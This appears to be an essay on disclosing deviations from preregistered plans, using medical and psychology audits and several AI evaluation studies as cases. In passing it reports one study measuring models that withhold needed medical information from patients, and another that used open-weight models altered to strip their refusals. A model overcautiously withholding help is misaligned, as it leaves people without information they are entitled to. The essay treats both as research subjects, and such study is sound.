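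## Reporting departures from the plan

Readers usually assume that a registered study followed its plan, and few check. When auditors in medicine and psychology did, they found that most of the studies they examined had departed from their plans without fully disclosing it.

### How often researchers follow their plans

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the reported outcomes with those the investigators had specified before each trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials. CONSORT lets investigators change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

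Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The 87% is high partly because each trial had planned about 14 outcomes, and one undeclared change was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19%) failed more seriously by leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether.

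The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that specifying outcomes beforehand "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair argument against forbidding changes, but the team had asked only for disclosure.

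Some editors also disputed the coding. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one hepatitis C trial. One concerned the share of patients with no detectable virus at "week 4". The investigators had planned to measure this four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors cited a figure from the fourth week of treatment. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six objections, and on this one they were clearly right. They accepted that they had miscoded two outcomes in other trials, out of 756 discrepancies. Because they had published every coding sheet, the trials' investigators could check their work.

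*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined articles that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. These articles had 38 plans, but four were too hard to identify with confidence and seven lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose. Most deviations involved the statistical analysis, the rules for excluding data or the sample size.

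The coding was again open to argument. Some authors said that having a few more or fewer participants than planned was not a deviation, or that removing duplicate IP addresses was too routine to need mentioning. Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 codings after hearing from the authors, and eight others remained in dispute. An earlier version of their paper had reported deviations in all 27 studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A solution to psychology's reproducibility problem just failed its first test*.

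Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so researchers with a vague plan could appear to have followed it more closely than researchers with a detailed one. Any count of studies with "at least one deviation" also favors less detailed plans. If researchers have an independent 10% chance of departing from each entry, 47% of plans with six entries will have a deviation, compared with 88% of plans with 20. The share of entries that researchers followed would be a fairer measure.

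Similar results appear beyond one journal's first attempts. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) checked 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed deviations, with most of the inconsistencies in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies, 65% of which had undisclosed deviations, although adherence improved between 2017 and 2020.

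No one seems to have made a comparable count for AI evaluations. An auditor could reasonably start with the nine other AI studies from 2026 that Xu and Chen list as having designs fixed in advance. The audit would also need studies whose authors registered a plan and never mentioned a deviation, because published deviation logs come from the researchers most willing to disclose. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours per trial. An AI agent could make a first pass through a plan and its code more quickly, as Codex did when it found the missing hashes in Xu and Chen's fourth study.

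### When a deviation improves a test

The audits counted deviations without asking whether they did any harm. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that some deviations improve a study. He considers their effect on validity, which is whether the conclusion really follows from the data, and on severity. A test of a claim is severe if it would probably have gone against the claim had the claim been false. Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate, and each could arise in an evaluation study:

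| Situation | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A provider withdraws a model |
| Error in the plan | The registered budget makes the task impossible |
| Missing information | The plan has no rule for requests that a content filter blocks |
| Violation of an untested assumption | The registered test treats related items as independent |
| False background hypothesis | The judge turns out to be unable to tell good answers from bad |

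Suppose the 400 items in the invented study come in 80 sets of five questions on the same topic. A model that knows a topic tends to get several of its questions right, so these items provide less evidence than 400 unrelated ones would. If the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3 within each set, the true standard error is √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 1.48, times the one in the registered analysis. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 19%. Correcting the standard error departs from the plan, but it makes the conclusion more valid and the test more severe.

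Other deviations improve validity but reduce severity. Suppose the researcher checks the items A got wrong and drops six because their reference answers are faulty. B had matched the faulty answer on three of the six. A's score rises from 312/400 (78.0%) to 312/394 (79.2%), while B's goes from 308/400 (77.0%) to 305/394 (77.4%), so A's lead grows from 1.0 to 1.8 points. Dropping the faulty items improves the test, but the researcher never looked for faults that had favoured A. Checking all 400 reference answers without seeing the models' replies would avoid this bias.

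Rubin (2025) doubts that readers can judge a test's severity at all once a plan allows for this kind of change, because nobody knows how often the whole procedure, including any deviations the researcher might have made, would produce a false positive. This is a strong objection to reporting only the revised analysis. If the researcher also publishes the registered analysis, readers can rely on it, unless the analysis was changed because the registered test was invalid. In that case, the revised result needs a test on new items.

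### IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) discloses a long list of departures from its registered plan, several of which affect the results. The study tested whether language models withhold medical information that people need. Six models answered 60 scenarios ten times each, giving 3,600 replies in the main run. In one of 22 matched pairs, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired asks how to come off a sedative safely with ten days of pills left, and a psychiatrist asks about much the same case. A judge gave each reply an omission score from 0 (nothing important missing) to 4 (no help at all).

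| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores every main-run reply in detail | It scored 245 of the 3,600 |
| The analysis leaves out pilot data | It included 540 pilot replies |
| Models receive no general instruction | They received a one-sentence instruction |
| Revise the scoring prompt if Opus's agreement with physicians is below 0.60 | Gringras did not run this check |
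| The first test uses an average for each scenario and leaves out empty replies | It counted every reply separately and scored empty ones as 4 |

The detailed evaluation covered 785 replies, of which 540 (69%) came from the pilot. The pilot ran six models five times on each of 18 scenarios. For the other 42 scenarios, Opus scored only the first reply from each model. This gave 245 replies instead of 252 because seven GPT-5.2 replies were missing. Scenarios entered the benchmark only if they triggered caution in at least four models during piloting. If any of the 540 pilot replies influenced that choice, their omission scores will tend to be too high, just as the best of eight prompts scores too well in the pilot used to choose it.

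The missing check matters because Opus scored harshly. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, marked 100 replies, but only seven also had a detailed score from Opus. On those seven, Opus's average omission score was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are very few, and the difference may come from the physicians' use of another judge's scoring guide, which limits the score if a reply offers at least one workable option. The registered check could have shown whether physicians agreed with Opus's scores.

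The first hypothesis was that every model's median omission score would exceed 0.5. All six models passed in the unregistered analysis that Gringras ran, but only five passed under the registered rules, with GPT-5.2 failing at p = .08. Of GPT-5.2's 125 scored replies, 18 were empty, and leaving them out lowers its average from 1.13 to 0.64. Scoring an empty reply as no help is defensible if the question is what users receive, but the registered plan excluded empty replies. The unregistered analysis also treated five replies to the same scenario as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. Since both rules changed at once, the two published results don't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

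The empty replies also reversed GPT-5.2's result on the matched pairs. It appeared to give doctors 0.52 points less than patients when the empty replies were included, but 0.41 points more when they were excluded. In the main run, it gave empty replies to 73 of the 220 doctors' prompts and to none of the 220 patients' prompts. Nearly all of the empty replies had used up the 2,048-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced answers.

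The study's main finding is that models tell doctors more than patients. Gringras followed the plan in leaving GPT-5.2 out of the overall average for this finding. Opus's scores gave an average gap of 0.38 points across the other five models. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the whole main run without any pilot data, and its scores gave a gap of 0.22 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36). The finding therefore holds despite the most serious departures from the plan, but the gap's size and its spread across models differ between the two sets of scores. For Opus's own replies, the gap was 0.65 in Opus's scores and 0.06 in Gemini 3 Flash's, where most of the overall gap came from Llama 4's replies.

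Gringras lists the departures in an appendix and gives the result under the registered rules in the main text. But the summary table calls the first hypothesis "supported" and puts the registered result, five out of six, in a footnote. It would have been better to put the registered result in the table and the other in the footnote.

### A failed threshold and a discarded run

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, did roughly that with a failed prediction. The study compared two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Each version made 5,400 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, and stated its confidence in each.

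One registered prediction was that the altered models would make fewer low-confidence decisions, meaning those with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less. Such decisions made up at most 0.2% of the total for every version, so the threshold was practically useless, as a pilot would probably have shown. Fafuła reported that the data did not confirm the prediction, then tried a threshold of 0.60 and labelled the result exploratory. At that threshold, low-confidence decisions rose from 16% to 30% in the altered Gemma, the opposite of the prediction. Readers can see both results and the order in which they came.

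Another prediction was that the altered models would use fewer words expressing doubt. The plan required the list of such words to be fixed before the run, but Fafuła wrote it afterwards and therefore treated this result as exploratory too. The altered Gemma expressed less doubt than the original when the list contained only words of uncertainty, but more when it also included words such as "although" and "but".

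Fafuła also discarded one complete run. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła repeated all of that version's decisions with the original model's template and checked that the two versions now received identical prompts. The fault was visible without looking at the predictions, so it was a sound reason for a rerun. But Fafuła had already used the discarded run in deciding whether to add 40 more companies to the first 20. The clean run also met the registered condition for adding them. The public data include only the clean run. Publishing the faulty one too would have let readers measure how much the template affected the results.

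The clean data supported the study's main registered prediction. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, and the altered Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than its original.

### Accounting for every model and run

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) proposes a standard table for reporting deviations from preregistered plans in psychology. Each deviation gets its own row, and researchers choose its type and the reason for it from a menu. A separate section covers "unregistered steps", which are decisions that the plan did not address or left unclear. This section helps with vague plans, which may produce few deviations but leave many decisions open.

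Willroth and Atherton also emailed 170 editors of psychology journals, and 34 answered their survey. The editors rated how a deviation would affect their view of a manuscript, from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The average was 3.3 for a deviation that was disclosed and explained, and 1.3 for one that the authors had not disclosed and that was discovered in peer review. Authors therefore seem to have little to lose by disclosing deviations, though the editors who replied may care more than most about openness.

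A flow diagram can show what happened to every model and run, which a table of deviations doesn't. Medical researchers use the one in CONSORT 2025, the current version of their trial reporting standard, to show how many patients were lost at each stage from recruitment to analysis, and why. Readers can check each number against the one before it.

An evaluation study can do the same for models, runs and judge passes. Suppose the example study has a registered list of substitutes, allows one repeat of a failed request, and plans three judge passes. Model F becomes unavailable after 250 items, and the researchers find in the log that the first judge pass used the wrong prompt.

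| Stage | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Models planned | 6 | A to F |
| Models started | 6 | A to F |
| Models lost | 1 | F, withdrawn by its provider after 250 items |
| Substitutes added | 1 | F2, first on the registered list |
| Models with full results | 6 | A to E, and F2 |
| Models with partial results | 1 | F, reported separately |
| Judge passes made | 4 | 10,476 verdicts |
| Judge passes superseded | 1 | 2,619 verdicts, made with the wrong prompt |
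| Judge passes used | 3 | 7,857 verdicts, averaged |

The runs need a separate table because failures may be concentrated in one model:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | F2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items assigned | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Items never attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| First attempts | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 250 | 400 | 2,650 |
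| Repeats of failed requests | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 26 |
| All runs attempted | 403 | 405 | 402 | 404 | 406 | 252 | 404 | 2,676 |
| Failed requests | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Refusals and unreadable replies | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Replies sent to the judge | 398 | 397 | 396 | 394 | 390 | 245 | 399 | 2,619 |

Of the 2,676 runs, 2,619 produced replies that the judge scored in each pass. The rest were failed requests, refusals and unreadable replies. The 30 refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong, as does one item for which E's request failed twice, so E's 220 right answers could have been 221. The final scores therefore cover 2,619 + 30 + 1 = 2,650 items, 2,400 for the six models with full results and 250 for F.

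The loss of F and the repeated judge pass are not deviations, because the plan had rules for both and the researcher followed them. The deviation table is for everything else:

| Planned | Done | What the team had seen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the 400 items as independent | Allowed for 80 sets of five related items | All scores | Margin of error on A's lead over B rises from 4.4 to 6.5 points; the two remain level |
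| Temperature 0 for all models | Default temperature for D, whose provider had removed the setting | No scores | Unknown for D; none on the comparison of A with B |
| Two people mark 100 answers to check the judge | They marked 60 | No scores | They agreed with the judge on 56 of 60, a less precise check than planned |
| No rule for replies that give two answers | Counted all seven as wrong | The replies, without model names | Accepting the last answer would give A one more right and B two more |

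The last row is an unregistered step. The third column, which has no equivalent in a flow diagram, is probably the most useful because it shows whether the scores could have influenced each decision. To fill in the fourth column, the researcher has to run both versions of the analysis wherever possible.

### The limits of disclosure

Long deviation logs can hide an important change among trivial ones. Fafuła's list includes both the failed prediction and a typing error in the start date. The editors Willroth and Atherton surveyed said they compared preregistered manuscripts with their plans about 65% of the time, and ordinary readers surely check much less often. Researchers should therefore list the deviations that affect the main conclusions first, and the abstract should mention any that change a conclusion.

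Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, reports a failed registered test in the abstract. The study tested ways to stop an AI assistant from revealing one person's private information to another. One registered prediction was that they would reduce answers about the wrong person. The comparison system made seven such errors and the new systems made none, which was too few to test the prediction. The abstract states that there were also too few to establish the planned overall conclusion.

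Outsiders cannot check a study's deviation table against a private registration. Only 29 of the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined had a public protocol from before the trial. One article said its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. A company that wants to keep an AI evaluation plan private could let an outside auditor compare the plan with the results and publish the number and type of deviations. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend entirely on the company's account.

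Some evaluators can't publish their items because developers might train models on them or because the items contain dangerous information. They can still publish the flow tables and each model's score on every item, with each item identified by a code number. Outsiders can then recalculate the results and see which items the evaluator dropped. Fafuła did something similar, releasing all 21,600 decisions but not the proprietary company briefings the models based them on. Anyone can therefore repeat the analysis, but collecting the decisions again requires access to the briefings.

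Readers can't tell from a code number whether a dropped item was really faulty. If an evaluator excludes ten questions as ambiguous and one model did badly on all ten, readers have good reason to be suspicious but no way to check. A second evaluator with access to the items could review them without seeing the scores. If the items are secret only to keep them out of training data, the evaluator can publish a hash of the file at the start and the items themselves once the test is no longer in use.

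Disclosure also requires researchers to have kept their records. Gringras did not keep the full records for the 245 main-run replies that Opus scored, but discloses exactly which records are missing. The omission scores for those replies are in a published table, so readers can recalculate the results based on omissions. They can't recalculate the results based on harmful advice.
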